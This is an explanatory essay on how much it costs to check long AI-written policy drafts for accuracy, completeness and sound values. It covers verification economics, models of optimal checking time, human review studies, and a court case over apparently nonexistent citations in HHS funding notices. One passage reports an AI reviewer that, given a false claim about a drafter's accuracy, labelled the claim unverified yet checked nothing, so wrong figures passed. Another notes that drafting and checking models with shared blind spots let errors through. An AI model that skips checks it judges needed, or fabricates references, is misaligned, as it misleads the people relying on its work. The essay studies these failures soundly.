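# Checking long AI-written essays and policy drafts for accuracy, completeness and sound values: what it costs and how it fails

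## Why writing a long draft is cheap and checking it is not

Large language models are computer programs that generate text piece by piece. Governments, companies and researchers now use them to write documents that used to take a person weeks, such as policy drafts, briefing papers and long essays. Some systems also search for sources and combine what they find into a long, referenced document called a deep research report. Someone should check that such documents are right before anyone acts on them, but this takes experts many hours, while drafting takes minutes. The verification gap is the difference between the effort needed to produce a draft and the effort needed to check it properly.

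Long before AI, an editor needed more time to check a statistic than an author needed to type it. But the author also had to spend weeks on the rest of the document, which kept the number of forty-page policy papers roughly in line with what editors and officials could read. A language model removes that limit on writing, while editors and officials can still read only about as much as before.

### What a checker has to establish

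Much of what a checker reads is claims, which are statements that evidence could show to be true or false. Factual fidelity is the degree to which a draft's claims match the evidence and its cited sources support the claims that rest on them. For example, a housing paper fails on factual fidelity if it cites a national survey for a 12 percent rise in rents when the survey's figure is 2 percent.

Completeness is the degree to which a draft contains what its purpose requires, including contrary evidence and the groups the policy would affect. A paper that recommends a rent cap but omits every study that found a fall in the supply of rented flats is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares how several chatbots, given the same analytical checklist, analysed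 a US rule, since revoked, on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. The analyses from ChatGPT and Claude covered the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms. Grok's treated the rule mainly as an export control document and left out the safety and oversight provisions. The paper notes that prompts, settings and model updates could all have contributed to the difference, and the task was to analyse a policy, which is easier than writing one. Still, an official who had only Grok's analysis would have had no obvious sentence to object to.

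A draft is normatively sound, or normatively aligned, if its recommendations and value choices fit its mandate and the law, and if someone could justify them to the people they affect. A draft fails this standard if its commissioners asked for a plan to reduce homelessness and it recommends faster evictions because they save money.

A draft can pass any one of the tests for accuracy, completeness and sound values and still fail the other two. The tests also differ in how a checker knows when to stop. A draft contains a finite number of claims to check for accuracy, but nobody has a list of what it omits. Two competent officials may also disagree about whether a recommendation is fair, even after reading all the available material.

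### The price of forty pages

This section estimates what it takes to write and check one invented document, an AI-written housing policy of 10,000 words, or about forty pages. It contains 200 claims (120 with a citation and 80 without), 60 references and 24 recommendations. The figures are round so that readers can follow the arithmetic and redo it with their own.

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the strongest models on public sale. Its list prices are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The example draft's 10,000 English words come to about 13,000 tokens, so the text of the draft costs 52 cents at that rate. Anthropic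 recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most office work, and it would produce the same text for 26 cents.

A draft with references also needs web searches. Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches in March 2026, according to its price page. The search results count as input tokens on top of that fee, according to its developer documentation. Suppose the system runs 100 searches and reads 5,000 tokens from each.

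| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | 13,000 output tokens | $40 per million | $0.52 |
| Searching | 100 searches | $10 per thousand | $1.00 |
| Reading the results | 500,000 input tokens | $8 per million | $4.00 |
| Total | | | $5.52 |

Real bills are higher because a model also works through intermediate reasoning, rereads its material and discards attempts. Franzen reports that whole tasks on a coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, cost an average of $6.72 with Fable 5.2 at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at the maximum setting. Even ten times the example's $5.52 is only about $55. At $60 an hour, $5.52 pays for about five and a half minutes of an analyst's time, or under two seconds for each of the 200 claims. Each later step of the check will add its own hours to this total.

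The breakdown of the bill is more troubling than its size, because nine-tenths of it pays for looking things up, and a system can skip that step. Writing the same 13,000 tokens from training alone costs 52 cents, and the output can still end with 60 references. An invented statistic costs the same per word to generate as a real one.

Readers used to be able to treat polish as a rough sign of effort, because someone who had written forty well-organised pages with sixty references had probably read at least some of those references. That inference no longer works. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on very capable AI, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that a model's fluency hides where it is weak, so the human reader has to be on guard everywhere and checking takes more work. They draw on field experiments by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants could not reliably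 tell the tasks that AI did well from the tasks on which it made things up.

### Why the checker pays more

One of the 80 uncited claims might be that 8,000 homes in a region stand empty. The checker has to work out which body counts empty homes, find the count, and make sure that it covers the right year and uses the same definition of "empty". If no such count turns up, the checker has to decide whether the figure is false or just hard to find. A citation shortens the search, but the checker still has to open the source and read enough of it to compare. Even at one minute per claim, which is far too little for most of them, checking all 200 claims would take three hours and twenty minutes.

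A generalist can confirm a population figure, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether a court ruling has the consequence the draft claims, or whether the evidence on a zoning reform applies to another city. Such experts are scarce and busy, and even they do poorly when they judge claims without looking anything up.

A draft's style tells a checker very little about its accuracy. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a large set of deliberately false or misleading news-style articles written by AI models. They used a language model to score each article for signs of source credibility, such as references to named agencies, reports and experts, and human annotators largely agreed with these scores. Articles with high scores named real people and organisations more often, but the scores were almost unrelated to whether evidence supported the articles' claims.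 In the wholly fabricated articles, the institutions tended to be real, and the inventions were concentrated among the experts and press contacts. So a checker who confirms that an agency exists has learned very little about whether the sentence that names it is true.

### What it costs a machine to check a machine

Huang and colleagues also compared the cost of writing with the cost of checking. Their collection holds 5,880 articles from seven models on 60 topics in fields such as health, finance and politics. They checked articles with a fact-checking agent, a language model that searches the web and reports whether it finds support for each claim. An article cost 1.45 cents to generate on average and 17.86 cents to check, about twelve times as much. The paper gives a range of 3 to 169 times across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest ratio (3.6) and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest.

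The ratio of 169 mostly reflects how cheap Grok 4.1 Fast is. The cost of checking varied little between drafting models, from 15 to 22 cents, while the cost of generation ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents.

The average also depends on search prices. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking bill, at 2.5 cents each. At the 1 cent listed on Anthropic's price page, the average check would cost about 11 cents, between seven and eight times as much as writing the article. The language-model part of the check alone costs 6.4 cents, more than four times as much as generating the article, so checking costs more than writing at either search price.

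Machines did both the writing and the checking, so the ratio shows that checking costs more than writing, but not how much human time a check takes. The articles were also deliberately false. A typical AI policy draft is meant to be accurate but contains scattered errors, which could make it easier or harder to check. The 17.86-cent checks also did not always produce an answer. The agent could search only public web pages, so it could not settle claims that needed an expert or unpublished data. The average leaves out the cost of settling those claims, which may well be the larger part of the cost of checking a policy draft.

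### Two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect the gap to widen. They treat the economy as a range of tasks and assign each task two costs. The first is the cost to automate:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Available knowledge here means public knowledge plus whatever private data a firm holds. The second is the cost to verify:

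cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the time it takes to write a long draft, but it doesn't speed up checking. Checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly, if at all, and on feedback latency, the time until it becomes clear whether an outcome was good.

The verifier's experience affects the second formula both directly and through the wage. A veteran checks faster, which lowers the cost, but charges more, which raises it. If wages rise more than in proportion to experience, as Catalini and colleagues think they often do at the top of a profession, checks by more experienced verifiers cost more. An organisation will pay for a check only if it costs less than the verification budget, which has to be calculated separately. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert checks where failure is expensive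 for whoever deploys the AI, as in healthcare and finance, but they expect organisations to go ahead without an expert where the harm falls on others or nobody can trace it.

A policy draft looks worst on feedback latency. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, but a housing policy may take years to show its effects, and in the model the verifier is responsible for the outcome all that time. In the example draft, only the forecasts and the 24 recommendations take that long to check. A checker can find out in an afternoon whether a survey contains a certain figure.

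The argument is theoretical, and much of its conclusion depends on the second formula, which leaves out computing power by assumption. The obvious reply is that AI can also check drafts, so the cost of checking would fall too as computing power grows. The VEX-Bench figures support this reply if one considers the amounts rather than their ratio. Eighteen cents buys about eleven seconds of the $60-an-hour analyst's time. If a machine check were as good as a human one, a twelvefold gap between two such small sums would matter little.

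Catalini and colleagues accept the point about cost and include it in their model, where the cost to verify is the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls as computing power grows. But they object that if the drafting model and the checking model have the same blind spots, errors pass through both, and the amount of work counted as verified holds steady while its real quality declines. Their model cannot show how often this happens with actual machine checkers, which has to be measured.

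AI drafting can still save time overall, even when the draft needs days of revision. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) describes working intensely for two days with an earlier model, Fable 5, on an academic paper, then spending three days revising the result alone because it fell short of Maynard's standards. Maynard estimated that the drafting had saved several weeks, so the three extra days still left a large gain. This is one academic's experience, and it concerns rewriting more than checking. Maynard also already knew the subject, and an official who receives such a draft without that knowledge would probably need longer.

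### Verifiable and open-ended work

How much of the gap machines can close depends on which tasks they do well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended ones. The paper makes this point about attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research, where most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify. Catalini and colleagues make a similar distinction, citing mathematical proofs and protein structures as cases where people can confirm an answer without retracing how the machine found it.

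For evidence on open-ended work, Kapoor and colleagues rely on two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents produced two machine-learning papers. Expert reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed. Both reviewers disliked the prose. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", which suggests that checking was slow even for someone with the right expertise.

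Two papers are a small sample. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) adds five more agent-written papers that show a similar pattern, although the reviewers this time were two language models. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.3 and 2.0 for clarity. They disagreed about how far a reader could verify the papers from the text alone, with one giving 4.3 and the other 2.8.

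None of these were policy papers, so applying the distinction to the example draft takes some judgement. The 120 cited claims seem relatively easy to verify, because a checker can open the source and compare. The 80 uncited claims are harder, since some need a quick search and others need a specialist. Checking the 24 recommendations is open-ended work, and so is looking for what the draft leaves out.

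## Deciding how much checking a draft needs

Before checking any sources, an office that receives the example draft has to decide how many hours to spend on it. The draft's length matters a great deal, because errors add up over forty pages even when the error rate per claim is low.

### How errors add up

Suppose an AI drafter gets 1% of its claims wrong. The example draft's 200 claims then contain two errors on average. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. A one-page brief with ten claims from the same drafter has just under a 10% chance of at least one error.

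Now suppose a checker catches 60% of the errors. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.4% per claim, but the draft still has a 55% chance of containing at least one escaped error, meaning an error that remains when someone relies on the document.

The assumed 60% catch rate isn't pessimistic. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check the papers. The worst system caught 30 errors, the best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. At those rates, the chance of an escaped error in the example draft would be 75%, 44% and 13% respectively. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those that occur naturally in drafts.

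An office would need a drafter that gets fewer than one claim in 3,900 wrong to be 95% sure that the draft contains no errors. If the drafter gets 1% of claims wrong, the office would need a checker who catches 97% of the errors to be equally sure.

These figures are correct only if errors are independent, but errors often aren't. *Right or Wrong?* (2016), a statistics blog post on validating long reports, notes that one mistake early in an analysis can spoil several results. A drafter that misreads a rent survey may repeat the misreading in six claims. When errors cluster, the average number of errors per draft stays the same, but more drafts have none and a few have many. The 87% is therefore somewhat too high.

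### When another minute of checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a check should last, using mathematics that Koopman developed in the 1940s for naval searches. The setting is a short draft that has at most one serious error, with probability q. If the error is there, the chance that a checker finds it within V minutes is

chance of finding it = 1 − exp(−V ÷ k)

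where k is the average time it takes to find an error. If k is 5 minutes, a checker finds the error within 5 minutes 63% of the time and within 15 minutes 95% of the time. Each further minute is worth less than the one before, because the error is less and less likely to be still there and unfound.

An error that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair. One that the checker misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later. So catching an error saves c − R minutes.

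Let x be the chance that the draft contains an error the checker hasn't found. The next minute of checking finds it with a chance of about x ÷ k, so on average that minute saves x × (c − R) ÷ k minutes. It is worth spending only if it saves more than the one minute it costs, which means only while x is larger than

q* = k ÷ (c − R)

This is the break-even error rate. If a draft's error rate starts below q*, checking costs more than it saves. If it starts above q*, the checker should continue until x has fallen to q*, which takes

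best checking time = k × ln(q ÷ q*)

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The break-even error rate is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

| Chance that the draft has an error (q) | Best checking time | Chance that an error escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
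| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The hardest number to supply is c, the time lost when an error escapes. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) names four things that determine how long an evaluation takes: how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how expert the evaluator is and what follows from relying on the result. The first three mostly affect k, and the last is c. Lijo does not measure c either, and its value depends on whose time counts. If an escaped error takes 60 minutes of the office's time and 540 minutes of the public's, an office that counts only its own time has a break-even error rate of 10%. It would send out drafts unchecked even if one in eleven were wrong, which would be the right choice if only its own time mattered. Catalini and colleagues expect the same behaviour wherever the harm falls on outsiders.

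### Why a better drafter makes the work faster but not cleaner

In the table, the chance of an escaped error is the same whether the drafter errs 30% or 1% of the time. In both cases, the checker stops when the remaining risk falls to q*, because another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. With a better drafter, the checker reaches that point sooner. The finished work has fewer errors only when the drafter's error rate is below q*, and then the draft should not be checked at all.

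Faster checking improves quality. If clear citations halve k from 5 minutes to 2.5, q* also halves, to 0.42%, and so does the share of drafts with an error that checking misses. For a drafter that errs 10% of the time, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to 8. For a drafter that errs 1% of the time, it rises from under a minute to about two, because checking was barely worth the time before and is now a good use of it.

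The exact result depends on the assumptions. Lijo's checker sets a checking time in advance and uses all of it. If the checker stops at the first error instead, slightly fewer errors escape from worse drafters (0.60% at an error rate of 30%, against 0.84% at 2%). The logarithm gives the right checking time only if errors turn up at the steady rate that the formula assumes.

### The cost of over-trust

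So far we have assumed that the checker knows the drafter's true error rate. Over-trust means believing that a drafter is more reliable than it is, and so checking too little. Suppose the drafter makes errors in 10% of briefs, but the checker believes the rate is 1%. The checker then spends less than a minute on each brief instead of about 12 minutes, and the chance of an escaped error rises tenfold, to 8.5%.

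By the checker's clock, this saves about 12 minutes per brief, including repairs that never happen. The additional escaped errors cost about 46 minutes per brief. The net loss is 33.5 minutes, and for a checker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, Lijo's general formula is

cost of over-trust = k × (m − 1 − ln m)

It applies as long as the checker still does some checking. By the same formula, a checker who makes the opposite mistake, believing the drafter is ten times worse than it is, wastes only 7 minutes per brief, so someone who has to guess an error rate should guess high. Lijo also proves a weaker result that doesn't depend on how quickly errors turn up: trusting the drafter too much never makes the checker slower or reduces the number of errors missed.

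An office that wants to stop checking altogether needs evidence that the error rate is below q*, and it can get that only by auditing drafts. If the true rate were exactly q*, the chance of n clean drafts in a row would be (1 − q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ q*. In Lijo's example, the office would have to audit 352 drafts on the same kind of task and find no errors in any of them.

Long drafts make it harder to show that an AI model is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one draft in twenty contains an error, an office would need to audit 59 drafts and find no errors. If each were as long as the example draft, this would take 197 hours even at one minute per claim, and a single error would raise the number of drafts needed. The result would also apply only to the model audited, so the office would have to start again with each new version.

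### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from financial filings made after the models' training data were collected. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up any line of the filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the drafter's error rate was above 4.5%.

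When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the change was more abrupt than the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It looked up nothing in three in four reviews at an error rate of 2%, and all nine lines in every review at 10% and above. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, also finds that slight changes in a worker's or an AI's ability can cause sudden switches between checking and not checking work. In both cases, a small misjudgement near the threshold can decide whether any checking happens.

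Lijo then told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes. It was no worse at recognising errors, since it corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

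Lijo planted the errors to control how often they occurred. The drafter, a smaller Anthropic model called Haiku 5.5, made none of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, a reviewer that knew nothing about the drafter checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting with the small model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. With no errors in 140 briefs, the error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is well under the 4.5% threshold, so the review was a waste at those stakes.

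This is good evidence against checking everything by default, but it doesn't apply to a forty-page draft. The briefs contained about 1,260 figures in total. If errors in them were independent, 1,260 correct figures would still be consistent with an error rate of 0.24% per figure. At that rate, a draft with 200 claims would have a 38% chance of at least one error. Copying figures from a financial filing is also easier than most of the work of writing a policy draft.

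Results on longer documents are much worse. Harvey LAB-AA tests whether models can write legal documents from several sources and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the test's main measure. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%. A missed requirement also counts as a failure, so factual errors are probably less common than these scores suggest.

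### Drafts with more than one error

Lijo's formula assumes at most one serious error per draft, but the example draft has two on average. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988 for programs with many bugs. If testers find each bug independently and at a steady rate, the best time to stop is when the expected number of bugs left falls to the same k ÷ (c − R). The main result therefore still holds, except that the constant quantity is now the expected number of errors left.

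Only k changes for a long draft. At three minutes per claim, one pass through the example draft takes ten hours. If a pass catches 60% of the errors, k is about 11 hours. The right amount of checking then depends heavily on how much harm a missed error would do.

| Extra cost of an error that escapes (c − R) | Best checking time | Expected errors left | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6.6 hours | 1.1 | 67% |
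| 100 hours | 32 hours | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1,000 hours | 57 hours | 0.011 | 1% |

If an office treats each remaining error as equivalent to ten hours of work, it should stop checking with more than half the errors still in the draft. If that seems unacceptable for a housing policy, the office considers an error worse than ten hours of extra work. With a drafter ten times as accurate, the check in the middle row takes 6.6 hours instead of 32 and still leaves 0.11 errors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that human effort on standard reports grows in proportion to their size when software can't check them. If so, longer drafts need proportionally more checking time.

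The table is optimistic in treating all errors as equally easy to find. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, gives an example in which readers catch 90% of errors on average, but some errors are harder to spot than others. After four readings, 22 times as many errors remain as a constant 90% catch rate would predict. Both numbers are tiny, but the same thing happens at lower catch rates. If one of the example draft's two errors is easy to find (90% caught per pass) and the other is hard (30%), the average is still 60%, but after three passes 0.34 errors remain instead of 0.13. Nearly all of that is the hard error, which may well be the one that matters in a policy draft.

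An office also has to estimate how many errors a draft contains. *Right or Wrong?* describes a method for this that biologists use to count animals. Two people check the same report separately. Suppose one finds 15 errors and the other finds 18, with six on both lists. The second person has then found 40% of the first person's errors. If those 18 errors are also 40% of the total, the report contains 45. Together the two have found 27, so about 18 remain. A formula that allows for some errors being harder to find gives a total of 64, with a range of 39 to 139. The method needs checkers who don't tend to miss the same errors. Two copies of the same AI model would find mostly the same errors, so the estimate would be too low.

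### How long people take

Lijo tested no people. The paper's closest human evidence is a recalculation from experiments by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, on a task they chose because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% got it right. At those rates, AI saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have over-trusted the AI or had little at stake, and Lijo says it isn't possible to tell which from the published data.

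The best-known source for review times is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations. It reports that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of its 220 public tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. The experts reported their own task times, which other professionals validated, and the review times come from logged grading time. So if an expert reviews every output, even a perfect AI that worked instantly could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109).

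GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred it to the human version only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the AI's version is worse than an expert's, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would without AI. With the older GPT-4o, this process was slower than having the expert do the task alone.

Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of the tasks. If we use that rate in the same calculation and keep the review time unchanged, an expert would spend about 170 minutes per task and work 2.4 times as fast as they would alone. Review would take up nearly two-thirds of that time, so further gains in accuracy can't help much unless reviewing gets faster too.

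The 109 minutes are only a rough guide to how long a real check takes. Graders were deciding which of several pieces of work was better, and nobody was going to act on the result. The calculation also assumes that review catches every unacceptable output and leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

Three studies from 2026 measured or asked about human time on documents:

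- **Reviewing research papers.** In *FactReview* (2026), people reviewing a paper alone took 95.6 minutes and found 5.6 of the issues on a reference list. With a report from an AI checking tool to hand, they found 9.4 issues in 24.8 minutes. That is about 17 minutes per issue without the tool and under three with it. In Lijo's terms the tool lowered k, and the reviews became both faster and better.
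- **Revising a climate report.** *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes how 13 authors took a partly AI-drafted report through 104 versions. They logged 46 hours and 33 minutes in the writing tool, and the reference list grew from 26 entries in an AI-generated draft to 67 at the end. The time includes writing as well as checking, and leaves out anything the authors did outside the tool.
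- **Approving medical reports.** Three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases for *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026). They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report saving significant time, because they were responsible for all of it and had to verify all of it.

The climate report is the closest to the example draft, and its 46 hours fall between the 32 and 57 hours in the table. This is weak support for the table's figures at best, because the authors were also writing.

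### Choosing which claims to check

An office that can't check all 200 claims could use an AI's stated confidence to choose which ones to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this on people who made decisions with an AI's help. With one way of displaying the AI's uncertainty, participants searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. With no display, the difference was not significant.

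*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much work such a signal could save on documents like those financial firms handle. The target was to leave at most 1% of the output wrong. When the AI gave no confidence ratings, a person had to review all of it. When the AI cited its sources and rated its confidence in each item, a person could review only the 49% of items it was least confident in, and the remaining errors stayed within the target in 17 of 20 setups. For the example draft, that would mean checking 98 claims instead of 200, saving about five hours per pass.

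Most of Ahuja's tasks, such as extracting fixed fields or matching names against a list, were more structured than a policy draft. The closest task was summarising long, real filings. There, the confidence ratings were almost useless for telling right items from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

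## Checking the references

The example draft's 120 cited claims draw on 60 references, so each reference is cited for two claims on average. A checker asks four questions about each reference. Does the source exist? Are its author, title, journal and date right? Does it support the sentences that cite it? Is it current, and a fair choice from the available evidence?

| Check | What the checker does | Amount of work | How well software copes |
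|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks for the source | 60 references | Well |
| Attribution | Compares author, title, journal and date with the real record | 60 references | Well, except with near matches |
| Support | Reads the relevant passage and compares it with the sentence | 120 claims | Unevenly |
| Currency and choice | Compares the source with the other evidence on the question | No fixed amount | Badly |

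### Why each check costs more than the one before

Suppose the draft says that rent caps cut new building by 15%, and cites a 2019 article in a housing journal. The checker can search for the title online or in a library catalogue to find out whether the article exists. This takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of housing. Software can check all 60 references at once by looking them up in public indexes of published research. But those indexes leave out some sources, such as council reports, consultants' papers and old books, so a person has to search by hand when a lookup fails. No search can prove that a document doesn't exist, so the most a careful checker can usually write is that it "appears not to exist".

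Checking attribution takes a little longer, because the checker has to compare each detail and decide whether a mismatch matters. A wrong year is harmless if the article first came out as a working paper that year, but naming an author who has never published in the named journal is a serious error. Software finds mismatches easily but is worse at telling harmless ones from serious ones.

To check that an article supports a claim, the checker has to read it. The article may report a 15% fall in one city, for flats only, in the two years after a cap came in. It may report a fall in planning applications, which the draft has turned into a fall in building. Or it may say other causes could explain the fall, while the draft says the caps caused it. The checker has to find the right passage or table, which might be on page 3 or page 90, and repeat this for every other claim that rests on the same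 article, so the work at this stage grows with the 120 claims rather than the 60 references. Software can compare a sentence with a passage, but only if it can get past the paywall and pick the right passage.

A draft can report a source accurately and still mislead. The journal may have published a correction, or a newer edition of the same survey may have replaced the figure. The article may also be the only one of ten studies to find a fall as large as 15%. The checker can't tell that from the article alone, and has to know the other nine studies or look for them. Software can flag a retraction or a newer edition, but deciding whether one study fairly represents a disputed field means judging the whole field, and specialists may disagree.

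### Thirteen hours

Checking existence and attribution takes 3 hours for the example draft, at three minutes per reference. Checking support takes another 10 hours, at five minutes per cited claim. The total of 13 hours costs $780 at the analyst's rate of $60 an hour, about 140 times the $5.52 it cost to produce the draft. It is also more than the ten hours estimated in the previous section for checking all 200 claims. That estimate assumed three minutes per claim, which is too little when someone has to read the source.

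The estimate depends mostly on the five minutes allowed per claim for checking support. If that took eight minutes, the total would be 19 hours. If existence and attribution took five minutes per reference instead of three, the total would only rise to 15. For the same reason, a tool that did all the existence and attribution checks perfectly would remove just 3 of the 13 hours, or 23%.

None of this includes time for checking whether the sources are current or were chosen selectively. A checker can look for a correction or a newer edition within the three minutes, but finding out whether the studies were picked to suit the draft's argument means searching for studies that contradict it. That is part of the search for what the draft leaves out, which takes hours more.

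Checking that a reference exists before comparing claims with it saves time. When a reference doesn't exist, the checker skips an average of two comparisons, which would take ten minutes in total. Someone still has to find a source for those claims or delete them.

### Seven articles on "body literacy"

In July 2026 the plaintiffs in a lawsuit ran these checks on two US government documents. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, for which Congress provided $101 million in 2026. After administrative costs, three-quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and the rest to testing new ones. On 23 June HHS published two notices of funding opportunity, which tell applicants what they must do to get a grant. Among other things, it now wanted them to teach "body literacy", which it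 defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later it ended most of the existing grants. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that HHS cancelled 53 of 67, worth nearly $70 million.

Two county governments, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued HHS on 14 July in Hennepin County v. HHS. The next day they filed *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). To support the motion, Kate Talmor looked up the seven journal articles that HHS cited in the notices and reported the results in a sworn declaration.

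Five of the seven were not where HHS said they were. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), two of them don't exist. For each of the other three, the journal HHS named had published nothing by the named author, but that author had published an article with a similar title in a different journal.

These three are the hardest to catch in a hurry. A search for the author and a few words of the title brings up a real article by a real person, and a tired checker will accept the reference. So will software that allows close matches, which it must do to avoid rejecting every reference with a misspelt name.

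Talmor then asked whether the real articles would have supported HHS's claims, if those were the articles it meant to cite. One is about rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviews how well family planning methods based on fertility awareness work, and HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who get body literacy education are "much more likely to remain abstinent". The brief says the review contains no such claim.

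Talmor's declaration was evidence for the plaintiffs, who had a strong reason to look for mistakes. But anyone with a library login can repeat the search, and HHS did not dispute the result when it had the chance. HHS's *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the agency considered the available evidence and that courts owe it deference, but the part defending the policy as reasonable doesn't mention the seven articles. HHS also gave no comment to the news service behind HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026).

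At the example draft's rates, checking that seven articles exist and have the right details takes 21 minutes, and checking one claim against each takes another 35. HHS could have done these checks in under an hour, and the plaintiffs did them within 22 days of publication. The notices also contain requirements with no citation, such as teaching young men how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal" may affect neural development. A reference check can't assess those requirements.

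### What the judge decided

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August 2026 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails that test if it relies on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, explains its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence, or makes a decision too implausible to be the product of expertise. The test is lenient because a judge may ask only whether the policy is reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether it is the best one.

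In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Cooper held that the new policy probably fails even this test, for several reasons. Some of its terms are too vague to follow. For example, HHS told grantees not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but never defined the word. Several of its requirements contradict the evidence or ignore part of the problem. HHS also changed course sharply without properly acknowledging or explaining the change.

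The 61-page opinion discusses the references under evidence, in one sentence and a quotation from Talmor's declaration. Cooper wrote that HHS had cited studies that appear not to exist or not to support its statements, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The plaintiffs had asked the court to infer that someone at HHS drafted the notices with AI, but Cooper made no finding about how the notices were written. The suspicion is reasonable, because a language model that writes references from memory tends to combine a plausible author, title and journal. But a careless person working from old notes could make some of the same mistakes.

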